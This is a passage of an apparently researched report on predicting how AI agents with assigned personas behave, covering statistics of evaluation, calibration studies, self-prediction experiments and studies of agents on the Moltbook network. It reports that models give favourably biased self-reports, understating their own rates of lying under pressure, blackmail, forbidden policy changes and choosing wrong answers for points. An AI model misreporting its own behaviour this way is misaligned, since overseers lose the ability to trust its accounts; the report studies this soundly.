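where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. For 0.7 and 0.9 this gives about 62 runs per persona. For 0.75 and 0.85 it gives about 250, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, automates this kind of calculation.

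Showing that a forecaster beats the base rate takes more runs. Forecasts of 70% for one persona and 90% for another get a better Brier score than a constant 80% only if the measured rates differ by more than 10 points. If the true gap is 20 points, showing that it exceeds 10 with 80% power takes about 235 runs per persona.

All these numbers assume that the runs are independent, which is true of repeated runs on one order. A company usually wants to know about orders in general, and runs on the same order resemble one another. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

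design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where *n* is the number of runs per order and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same order. In the example with two suppliers, the order accounts for 36% of the variance among single runs, so *ρ* is 0.36. With 20 runs on each of ten such orders, the design effect is 7.84. The 200 runs are then only as informative about the average approval rate as 26 runs on 26 different orders.

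Treating related questions as independent can make results look far more precise than they are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Repeating the same questions also has diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half, but more repetition can never reduce it by more than two-thirds.

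Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the runs vary less, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. At a temperature of zero, the persona's effect on the purchasing agent could disappear from the data.

### The noise ceiling

Even perfect forecasts of behaviour rates won't match rates measured from a few runs each. The noise ceiling is the best score a perfect predictor could get under these conditions. Brain researchers use the same idea because the same picture or sound produces a somewhat different brain response each time.

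Suppose ten personas have true approval rates evenly spaced from 70% to 90%. If researchers run each persona 20 times, the correlation between the true and measured rates will average only about 0.6. With 100 runs each, it will average about 0.85. A forecaster whose predictions correlate at 0.5 with the measured rates has therefore done very well if each persona was run 20 times, but less well if each was run 100 times.

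In practice, nobody knows the true rates. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, describe a simulation method, which we can adapt to behaviour rates as follows:

1. Estimate how much of the variance in the measured rates comes from random variation between runs, and subtract it. What remains is the variance of the true rates.
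2. Draw a set of artificial true rates with that variance.
3. Simulate the actual number of runs for each artificial rate, and calculate the rates that a researcher would have measured.
4. Correlate the artificial true rates with the simulated measurements, repeat many times and take the average.

The subtraction matters because measured rates are more spread out than true ones. In the example with 20 runs, researchers who treated the measured rates as true would estimate a ceiling of nearly 0.8 instead of 0.6, and a good forecaster would look mediocre.

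Lage-Castellanos and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't need simulation. It splits the runs into two halves and correlates the rates from each. If that correlation is *r*, the reliability of the full set is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), and the ceiling for a perfect predictor is the square root of that reliability.

Blandfort and Pawar used simulation to estimate a ceiling for each combination of model and behavioural test, and excluded combinations with a reliability below 0.5. They also excluded nine combinations in which the model never showed the behaviour, because there were no differences to predict. These exclusions did not depend on the forecasts, so they could not favour one forecaster over another. But they restrict the conclusions to behaviour that varies, and a forecaster gets no credit for correctly predicting that a model will never show a behaviour.

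More runs raise the best possible score only for forecasts of rates. For a forecast of a single run, that score depends only on how often the behaviour occurs. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) derives the equivalent result for single brain recordings.

### A sound test, step by step

A test of whether a role description helps to predict an agent should proceed in this order:

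1. Define the behaviour and how to grade it. "Approves the order" needs a rule for runs in which the agent approves half the quantity or never decides. Where possible, let software check for a specific action. In one of their tests, Blandfort and Pawar counted a violation whenever the agent issued a forbidden command to a reservation database. If a language model does the grading, keep its version and prompt fixed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability also has to specify the operating conditions, which here include the model, the full prompt, the tools and the temperature.

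2. Record the forecasts before running the agent, along with what each forecaster knew. Write down the main hypotheses as well, so that nobody can choose the most flattering comparison afterwards.

3. Hold out whole personas and whole tasks. If a forecaster has studied past runs, a random selection of new runs will include the same personas and orders, and the test will reward memory. Blandfort and Pawar reserved every cybersecurity scenario in one test for the final evaluation. They also kept another test out of all their tuning.

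4. Run every persona on every task, repeatedly, at the temperature the agent will normally use. Calculate the number of runs in advance.

5. Score simpler forecasts on the same runs. One should give the average rate for the task across all personas, and another the rate for the same agent without a persona. If the persona forecast doesn't beat both, the description has added nothing useful. Compare the forecasts case by case, because they all face the same easy and hard tasks.

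6. Calculate the uncertainty from whole personas and tasks. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and recalculates the result. Here it should draw entire personas or tasks with all their runs, because drawing single runs would treat them as independent. The number of groups matters too. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 for the usual correction, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups a test meant to give 5% false positives gives 8–12%.

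The results apply to the configuration the researchers tested. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to the prompt, model or tools and retesting whatever it affects.

### Token probabilities and users' likes

Two studies from late 2026 measured the calibration of language models' own probabilities. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) used comments on the Luxembourgish news site RTL.lu. The researchers told a model that it was a social media user, showed it 3 to 72 of a real user's earlier reactions, and asked whether that user would like or dislike the next comment. The model answered with a single token, 1 or 0, and the researchers used the probabilities of those tokens as its forecast.

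They tested two small open models, the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Ministral 3, on 13,759 reactions from 783 users. They then trained both models on other users' reactions and repeated the test. For comparison, a statistical baseline used the share of likes among the user's earlier reactions.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical baseline | 59.0% | 0.248 | 0.064 |
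| 3B model | 49.1% | 0.281 | 0.165 |
| 8B model | 53.6% | 0.294 | 0.200 |
| 3B model, trained | 70.9% | 0.188 | 0.009 |
| 8B model, trained | 75.8% | 0.162 | 0.006 |

Before training, the larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated. Its average confidence was 72% when it was wrong and 75% when it was right, so its confidence barely helped identify errors.

The statistical baseline is easy to beat. Likes made up 61% of all reactions in the dataset, so forecasting 61% every time would have scored about 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238, better than the baseline and both untrained models. Relative to that forecast, the trained 8B model has a skill of about 32% and the untrained one about −23%.

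Schwager and colleagues calibrated the probabilities against what real users did. The same probabilities can forecast the agent's own behaviour almost perfectly, even when they forecast the user's poorly. When the untrained model gives "like" a probability of 72%, software that samples at a temperature of 1 will output "like" in about 72% of runs.

### An agent's forecasts of its own success

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, calibrated an agent's forecasts against the final outcome of its own run. The agent, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, carried out household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. With every action, it stated a probability from 0 to 100 that the run would eventually succeed. Hathidara then trained the agent with four variants of a reward that was higher when these forecasts had a better Brier score.

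Over all steps, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Most of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, but the untrained agent's average forecast was 47.5%. Training lowered that average to between 8% and 16%. Hathidara points out that a constant forecast at the base rate would have an ECE near zero, and its Brier score would be 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. Relative to that constant forecast, the trained agents' skill ranged from about zero to 18%.

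The first three steps are a fairer test, because long, failing runs don't dominate them. About 20% of these steps belonged to successful runs, so a constant forecast of that rate would have scored 0.161. The trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, a skill of 2–15%.

Hathidara also measured how well the forecasts separated success from failure, using the probability that a random step from a successful run has a higher forecast than one from a failed run (0.5 is chance). In the first three steps, this probability rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent trained only to use the right format. But over all steps, a rule that gave later steps lower forecasts matched or beat every trained agent. The rule worked because long runs usually fail, but it was no better than chance in the first three steps.

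Training made the agent better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but Hathidara found no detectable improvement in how well it distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task. In a second game, TextWorld, training did help it distinguish attempts in the first few steps, but the advantage disappeared over the whole run.

Predicting whether an agent will succeed is also different from predicting what it will choose. Success depends on the agent's ability and on the task, and Hathidara did not vary the persona. A purchasing agent could be well calibrated about whether it will finish processing an order but badly calibrated about whether it will approve the order.

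## Who makes the forecast: the agent, an outside analyst or a record of past behaviour

The easiest forecast to get comes from the agent itself. A company can describe an order to its purchasing agent and ask how often it would approve similar orders. The company can also ask another model, or use a record of past behaviour instead. Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* compares these sources on the same targets.

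### Fifteen methods on the same tests

The nine tests cover very different behaviour. In one, a model answers an exam question correctly, a user insists on a different answer, and the researchers record how often the model gives in. In another, the model works as an airline's customer-service agent, and customers press it to make changes that the airline's policy forbids. Others test for lying under pressure, blackmail, and discrimination in decisions such as loans. One measures how many exam questions the model gets right.

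Each test has many conditions, such as the subjects of the exam, and the model has a separate behaviour rate in each. A forecasting method predicts a rate for every condition. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, averaged over the combinations of model and test, so a method that always predicts the same rate scores zero. A high score means the method can identify the conditions in which a particular model shows the behaviour most often.

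The twelve entries were six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning switched off and on. Blandfort and Pawar tuned their fifteen methods on one part of the data and wrote down what they expected to find. They then scored the methods once on conditions they had held back. These are the main results:

| Source of the forecast | Information | Correlation |
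|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | The same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
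| Other models, each about itself (average) | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | Their rates in the same conditions | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact questions in view, models did about as well when they forecast the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" as when they forecast their own (the difference between 0.28 and 0.24 could be due to chance). Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, though some of that advantage may come from averaging, which cancels out individual errors. Without averaging, each model's answers still predicted its own behaviour only about as well as that of other models (correlations of 0.27 and 0.25).

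Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but very little knowledge of their own peculiarities. The more capable models' self-reports were no more accurate than the smaller models' on the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

The form of the question also matters. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers described two situations and asked in which one the model would be more likely to act, and 0.04 when they asked for a rate. A company that can only make forecasts by asking its agent might therefore learn more from "Which of these two orders would you be more likely to approve?" than from "How often would you approve this order?"

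### What other models' behaviour reveals

The best method averaged the other models' measured rates for each condition, with no input from the model being predicted. This works when a situation affects most models in the same way. An exam subject that is hard for eleven models is usually hard for the twelfth, and the correlation for exam scores was 0.83. The correlation was 0.89 on a test in which a wrong answer earns more points than the right one, but −0.09 for forbidden changes to airline bookings.

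These differences show how much there is for a model to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's reliable variation that other models don't share as

1 − (r/c)²,

where *r* is the correlation with the other models' average and *c* is the noise ceiling. The share is about 4% for exam scores and about 97% for one of the airline tests. A poor self-report about exam scores therefore means little, because there is hardly anything specific to the model to report. On the airline test for forbidden changes there was a great deal, and self-prediction with the opening of each conversation in view still reached only 0.11. That figure is rough, since the test had only seven held-back conditions, and the model would have had to foresee how a long conversation would develop.

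The cross-model average has an advantage over self-reports because it uses real runs in the same conditions it predicts, while a self-report may be based only on a description. Blandfort and Pawar use the average to measure what models have in common and do not require self-reports to beat it. A company that can run several other models on its orders can usually run its own agent on them too, so the average is more useful when the agent is too expensive to run repeatedly or isn't available yet.

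Running the target model on substitute scenarios did not predict its behaviour in the original tests well. In one method, another model wrote new scenarios from a description of each condition, and the researchers measured how the target model behaved in them. The correlation with the original rates was only 0.14, and it did not improve when the scenario writer also saw the original questions. The exception was the test that included blackmail, where the version that used only descriptions reached 0.56 and beat every other method. So although a trial run is good evidence about the same task, it may be poor evidence about one that only looks similar.

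### The favourable bias in self-reports

In six of the tests, a high rate means harmful behaviour. On these, the models forecast lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general in the same situations. The gap was 15 percentage points when they worked from a description and 9 points when they had the exact questions. For exam scores, where higher is better, they forecast higher scores for themselves, by 7 points from a description and 2 points from the exact questions. A preference for low numbers therefore cannot fully explain the bias. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but they had predicted beforehand that self-reports would understate the measured rates.

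Part of the explanation seems to be how models interpret the question. They tend to state a policy, such as "I would not", when asked what they would do, and to estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents in general. Naming the behaviour openly made the denials stronger. One Gemini model's average forecast fell from 75% to zero after the researchers explained that the behaviour consisted of picking a wrong answer for points.

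Asking about AI agents in general reduces the bias but not the size of the errors. Forecasts made this way from a description were too low by 7 points on average, compared with 19 for self-reports, but their average error, ignoring direction, was slightly larger, at 27 points against 25. Forecasts that were much too high offset others that were too low. On the test with points for wrong answers, for example, they were 31 points too high. A company should therefore check such forecasts against some measured rates before relying on them.

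### An outside analyst with the same record

An outside model made better use of the agents' records than the agents did, so the results don't support the idea that an agent has an advantage in interpreting its own record. Claude Sonnet 4 received each model's name and its measured rates in other conditions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.28 with the behaviour. The models' own forecasts from the same record had a correlation of 0.19, and the difference was larger than chance would explain.

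Sonnet 4 might just be better at forecasting than many of the models it analysed. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar gave six models both their own records and one another's. The correlation averaged 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another model's. Naming the model that produced the record made no difference either. A company can therefore give its agent's record to whichever model forecasts best.

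The record was much more informative for some behaviours than for others. The analyst's correlation was 0.66 for lying under pressure but −0.12 for forbidden airline changes, where a few measured rates evidently showed no pattern that held in the remaining conditions.

### Training a model on its own record

Developers could also train a model to know its own habits. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four open models. In each training example, they showed the model several yes-or-no questions of one kind, asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes", and supplied the measured rate. They tested the models on 40 kinds of question held out of training. They targeted the model's tendency to say "yes" regardless of the question, because this tendency differs between models far more than the plain rate of "yes" answers does.

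The training made the models' forecasts much more accurate, raising the correlation between predicted and measured tendencies from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma 4 31B. But it also changed how the models answered the questions, shifting their tendencies by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Gemma. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both the forecasts and the behaviour, so training that improves the forecasts can also change the behaviour.

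After training, Qwen 2.5 72B described its old behaviour better (correlation 0.95) than its new behaviour (0.85). Retraining it on newly measured rates could change its behaviour again. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because the process ends only when a round of training doesn't change the behaviour the model is learning to describe. The gains were also narrow, as none of the training methods produced a general improvement across the other tests.

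An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2025), had reached a more optimistic conclusion. Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own next response, such as its second word. A model predicted its own responses better than a second model trained on those responses did, which they took as evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training and also found large gains. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, when always naming the most common answer would have scored 43%. Yet the correlation between its self-reports and the behavioural tests rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

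Both results can be true because the prediction targets are different. A model that has just read a prompt may already have computed much of what determines its next response, so training only has to teach it to report that. A behaviour rate depends on responses to many prompts, so no single computation contains it. Blandfort and Pawar offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it by examining a model's internals.

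### What follows for assigned personas

*Strangers to Themselves* varied the situations and the models but not assigned personas. Some tests gave the model a job, such as airline agent, but the study did not isolate the job's effect. The correlations therefore don't measure how well an agent can predict how a persona such as "cautious" would change its behaviour, and any conclusion about personas is an inference.

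An agent asked to forecast its behaviour as a cautious purchasing officer will probably describe how such officers generally behave. Another model that reads the same role description could probably give much the same answer. This would fit the trust-game experiment described earlier, in which models overestimated how much their personas' traits would affect the money they sent. The favourable bias might also take a different form, with an agent overstating whatever its description presents as a virtue. Nobody has shown this for caution, but a company could easily check by comparing the agent's forecasts with its actual approval rates.

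The cross-model average may be less reliable for personas than for situations. In the programming study, for example, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.8 gave disclaimers as the librarian would have been a very poor forecast of GPT-5.5's rate.

Someone who can inspect a model's activations may be able to predict its preferences even when its persona changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the activations. The researchers trained them to predict which of two tasks Gemma 3 27B or Qwen 3.5 122B would choose. According to a summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, a probe trained on the default assistant also predicted the choices of very different personas, including an evil one that tended to prefer what the assistant disliked. Most companies that use models over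 the internet don't have access to the activations.

### Stated preferences and later choices

A model's statements can predict its behaviour very well when they concern nearly the same choice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models, which they do not name. They asked each model to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time, and turned the choices into a ranking. This ranking agreed closely with the order the model gave when asked to rank 36 of the recipients directly (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92).

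In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice correlated with their stated preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to give advice more often when asked about recipients they had ranked low (0.57 to 0.83).

These correlations are far higher than 0.04, but the forecast is also much easier, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are almost the same question, just as the questionnaire about careless mistakes was almost a copy of the persona's description. Blandfort and Pawar add that studies of this kind lack a comparison with other models. If all five models favoured the same recipients, one model's ranking would predict another's advice, so the correlations would not demonstrate self-knowledge, though this hardly matters to a forecaster who only wants to know the advice.

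The models' preferences were of little use for predicting how well they worked. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. In one of the first two, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Longer tasks with tools, including research questions and cybersecurity challenges, showed no effect, but there were too few runs to detect a small one.

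*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) likewise reports a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour, but allows that preferences could influence behaviour in settings it did not test. How researchers ask about preferences may also affect the result. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), who studied 24 models, warn that a forced choice between two options mixes a model's preferences with effects of the question format. In the donation study, forced choices closely matched direct rankings, which suggests that the question format was not a major problem there.

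### Predicting decisions from a stated belief

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports the strongest evidence that a model's statements can predict its decisions in new settings. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three domains and asked them to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked for 16 separate outputs, including a stated probability and a range of decisions that depended on it.

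They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict the outputs they had withheld. For decisions with a stated threshold, the formula is

logit P(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where *z* is the belief, *τ* is the threshold, and logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). The slope *β* measures how sharply the model's choices change around the threshold, and *α* measures a general tendency to act or not to act.

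Suppose *α* = 0, *β* = 4, and an agent should hold an invoice for checking if the probability of fraud exceeds 20%. If the agent believes the probability is 30%, the formula gives a 90% chance that it holds the invoice. If it believes the probability is 15%, the chance is 20%. A forecaster who knows the agent's belief can therefore predict the decision fairly well, even though the decision is random.

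The researchers stated the same threshold in three forms: as a probability, as how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, and as a bet. A threshold of 20%, for instance, is equivalent to a bet that gains four points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. They estimated *α* and *β* from two of these forms and predicted decisions in the third. They also estimated them in two domains and predicted decisions in the third.

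For the most capable models, the predictions in new forms and new domains accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Accuracy fell much more for weaker models, whose thresholds often depended on the wording. Many, for example, acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet.

A forecaster may not need many answers to estimate the belief. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other answers gave together. But the belief may depend partly on the run. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the model's reasoning. An answer from the current run therefore usually predicts the next decision better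 than an answer from another run.

Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's decisions about a case from its other answers about the same case. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would do something across a whole class of situations, and much of that behaviour would reflect badly on them. These results are compatible. A purchasing agent's estimate that a supplier will fail to deliver an order may be a good guide to whether it approves that order, but its claim that it "rarely approves risky orders" deserves much less trust. Smolin and Wilder did not assign personas, so their results don't show whether calling an agent "cautious" would change its beliefs, its thresholds or neither.

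### Learning an unknown agent from its past games

An agent that deals with other companies' agents usually can't see their prompts. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) measured how much a forecaster can learn about such an agent from a few past games. They tested this on 91 agents that student teams had built for a competition with a $2,000 prize. All ran on small Gemini 2.5 models but differed in their prompts and in the ordinary code around the model.

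The agents either split a sum of money or haggled over the price of an item, sending messages along with their offers. The forecaster predicted whether an agent would accept an offer, using the current game, the messages so far, 0 to 16 complete earlier games by the same agent, and data on how 13 other language models played under identical prompts. Accuracy was the probability that an offer the agent accepted received a higher forecast than one it rejected, so 0.5 is chance.

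In the games about splitting money, the best forecaster scored 0.67 without any earlier games by the agent and 0.83 with 16 games, which contained roughly 50 recorded decisions (about three per game). General knowledge of how models bargain helped the forecasts, and the agent's own record added about as much again.

The researchers also gave the forecaster the same data without the marker showing which games belonged to the target agent. For one version of the forecaster, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.78 in the games about splitting money but only from 0.83 to 0.82 in the haggling games. Removing the current offer and the state of the game lowered the haggling score far more, to 0.62. Knowing who the agent is may therefore do little to improve a forecast when the situation largely determines the decision.

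The best forecaster combined a small language model with a statistical program. Shapira and colleagues had the model read the current game, then discarded its answer and passed its activations to the program, along with the offers and the earlier games. With 16 games, this method beat direct forecasts from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash by 6 to 7 percentage points. It also predicted the next offer on a split of $10,000 to within about $473, compared with $552 without the activations.

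These scores measure how well the forecasts rank offers, not how well the forecasts are calibrated. The agents differed in code as well as prompts, and no forecaster saw the prompts. So the study shows how much a record can reveal about a hidden agent, but not how many past games would be as informative as a role description.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave agents 24 personas that differed in their concern for their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The agents played three games in which each player's interests conflict with the group's, such as deciding how much to take from a shared resource. The researchers used the agents' choices to estimate how much weight each agent gave to the four concerns. In the same calculation, they estimated habits such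 as planning only one step ahead or repeating the previous action, because a short-sighted agent can look like a selfish one.

The estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others, but preferences measured with 15 standard tests from economics and psychology did not consistently help. The weights broadly matched the assigned profiles, though the match varied between games and language models. Abels and colleagues' results suggest that a company reusing its "cautious" description for a travel agent would better predict that agent's behaviour by starting from the purchasing agent's decisions than from its answers to a questionnaire about caution.

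### What past behaviour can rule out

Even a perfect record of an agent's past behaviour may not determine its next choice if the setting changes. Bellot and colleagues calculated how uncertain that choice remains for their idealised agent, and their example of two medical treatments shows how the calculation works.

The new patients all take a second drug, which gives them the same blood pressure. In the past data, 40% of patients had that blood pressure anyway. Among them, the first treatment succeeded half the time and the second always did. For the other 60%, nobody has observed what either treatment would do at that blood pressure. The system's internal model could contain any success rate for these patients without contradicting the data. In the whole population, the rates it expects could therefore be:

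- First treatment: from 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% up to 20% + 60% = 80%
- Second treatment: from 0.4 × 1 = 40% up to 40% + 60% = 100%

Because the ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either choice. An observer can rule out an action only if its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. If a share *q* of past patients had the relevant blood pressure, and the two treatments succeeded in shares *a* and *b* of them, the observer can rule out the first treatment when

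qb > qa + (1 − q).

With success rates of 50% and 100%, this requires *q* to be more than two-thirds. If *q* is half or less, the observer can never rule out a treatment, however much the two treatments' past results differ. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it makes the estimates of *a*, *b* and *q* more precise but adds no information about the unobserved patients.

If an agent has only two possible actions, ruling one out identifies the other, so an agent that is weakly predictable is also strongly predictable. With three or more, an observer might rule out a dangerous action without knowing which of the safe ones the agent will take. Weak predictability may be enough for a company whose main concern is that the agent never approves a fraudulent order.

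Observations from several different settings narrow the ranges. A vague warning widens them, because if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, past behaviour can't rule out any action. The ranges also widen if the system's beliefs about the old setting are slightly wrong. In the example, the second treatment could be as much as 40 percentage points worse than the first, or 55 points worse if the beliefs can be off by a total variation distance of 0.1.

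These are limits on certainty, and a forecaster who accepts some risk of error can often do better. Smolin and Wilder's predictions carried over to new domains without a theorem to guarantee it, though the researchers still had the model's answers about each new case. A company whose purchasing agent will soon deal with a new kind of supplier can get similar evidence from a few trial orders, which may be more useful than another thousand records of orders from familiar suppliers.

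## What identity files and public profiles predict in deployed agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the role descriptions themselves, but someone who meets an agent on the open internet usually sees only its public profile. Evidence from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents mentioned earlier, suggests that private descriptions matter a great deal for predicting what an agent will do, while public profiles hardly help.

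### A private file and a public profile

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, with thousands of communities in which agents post, comment and vote. Officially, people may only watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer, where it may also draft messages or manage files.

The owner sets the agent's identity in a text file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw inserts into the system prompt. SOUL.md is therefore what this report calls a role description. A second file, AGENTS.md, holds operating rules, and a third, HEARTBEAT.md, holds a checklist that the agent works through at regular intervals.

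These files are private. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that visitors to Moltbook see only a short profile, which the agent writes when it registers. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) reports that 63% of the active agents in its sample had a profile, with a median length of 33 characters. One profile read "An AI lobster exploring the AI world".

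### Thirteen agents for a week

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. A timer started each agent about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent. All 13 had the same checklist, which included answering replies, reading new posts, commenting and voting.

A control agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenClaw's default SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. Four agents differed from it in SOUL.md, four in the language model and four in AGENTS.md. The four new SOUL.md personas were Oracle, who speaks rarely and cryptically; Explainer, an enthusiastic teacher; Contrarian, who looks for the objection nobody has raised; and Mirror, who adopts the other speaker's tone.

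To measure contradiction, the researchers counted phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but", and divided by the number of sentences.

| Agent | Words per post or comment | Contradiction | Questions | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 92 | 11% | 8% | 8 |
| Oracle | 9 | 3% | 0% | 5 |
| Explainer | 261 | 11% | 6% | 9 |
| Contrarian | 122 | 33% | 23% | 7 |
| Mirror | 84 | 8% | 5% | 4 |
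| Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 | 16% | 2% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 191 | 20% | 2% | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 96 | 15% | 0% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144 | 14% | 3% | 6 |

With the model fixed, changing SOUL.md moved the average length from 9 to 261 words, a factor of 28, and the contradiction measure from 3% to 33%. Among the four agents with different models, the longest average was only 2.3 times the shortest, and contradiction ranged from 14% to 20%. The four versions of AGENTS.md had even less effect, with averages of 66 to 93 words and contradiction of 5% to 7%. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file has the strongest influence on behaviour.

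### What the persona files asked for

The difference in length between Oracle and Explainer is far too large to be due to chance, but their files nearly set the length directly. Oracle's includes the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph", while Explainer's calls for every idea to be "fully unpacked". The files for Contrarian and Mirror don't mention length, and those two agents averaged 122 and 84 words, a narrower range than the one between models.

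The same is true of contradiction. Contrarian's file is about disagreeing, and without that agent, the persona agents' rates ranged from 3% to 11%, about as wide a range as the models'. As in the investigation games, descriptions that name an action seem to have the most predictable effects.

Other results would have been harder to predict. Contrarian's file describes it as "intellectually confident", yet it used hedging phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" more than three times as often as the control. GPT 5.4 with the default SOUL.md asked as few questions as Oracle, whose file forbids asking questions.

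The timer's message may also have strengthened the personas. In every session, the message to the control and the persona agents included the instruction to "engage per your SOUL.md personality". Ordinary agents don't get this reminder, because OpenClaw's default message refers only to the checklist. The message for the four agents with other models didn't mention SOUL.md either, so the control is an imperfect comparison for them.

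A larger weakness is that each condition had only one agent. Without a second Oracle, we can't tell how much two agents with the same file would differ. The 400 sessions don't solve this, because OpenClaw kept each agent in one continuing session, where its earlier posts could influence later ones.

Ghost and Sentinel, two of the agents with modified rules, illustrate the risk. Both had the same cautious instructions, including one not to engage when uncertain, but Ghost kept no memory between sessions. Ghost was active in 11 communities, the most of any agent, and Sentinel in only 4. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory doesn't become attached to particular communities. But in the pair with full autonomy, the agent without memory was active in fewer communities than the other (5 compared with 8). Chance differences between individual agents could explain both results.

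The measures are also crude. The word "but" counts as contradiction even in "small but useful", and the averages mix posts with comments, which may differ in length. None of the measures covers a decision such as whether to approve an order.

### Profiles and posts across the platform

Studies of the whole platform, by contrast, suggest that an agent's profile predicts little about its posts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. On average, 2.3% of the different words in an agent's profile and posts appeared in both, and 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched the topic of their profile.

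Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, measured how similar each post or comment was to its author's profile in meaning rather than wording. They used a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. They also paired posts and comments with the profiles of randomly chosen agents, and set a similarity threshold that only 5% of these random pairs exceeded. When paired with their own authors' profiles, 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments exceeded it.

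Agents' posts became less similar to their profiles as the agents interacted more. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average of similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Feng and colleagues also compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted one. They found that the later posts were less similar to the profile for 71% of agents, and interpret this as a sign that social rewards draw agents away from their personas. But if similarity falls over time, later posts would be less similar even if votes had no effect. Part of the decline could also come from newcomers introducing themselves, since an introduction resembles a profile.

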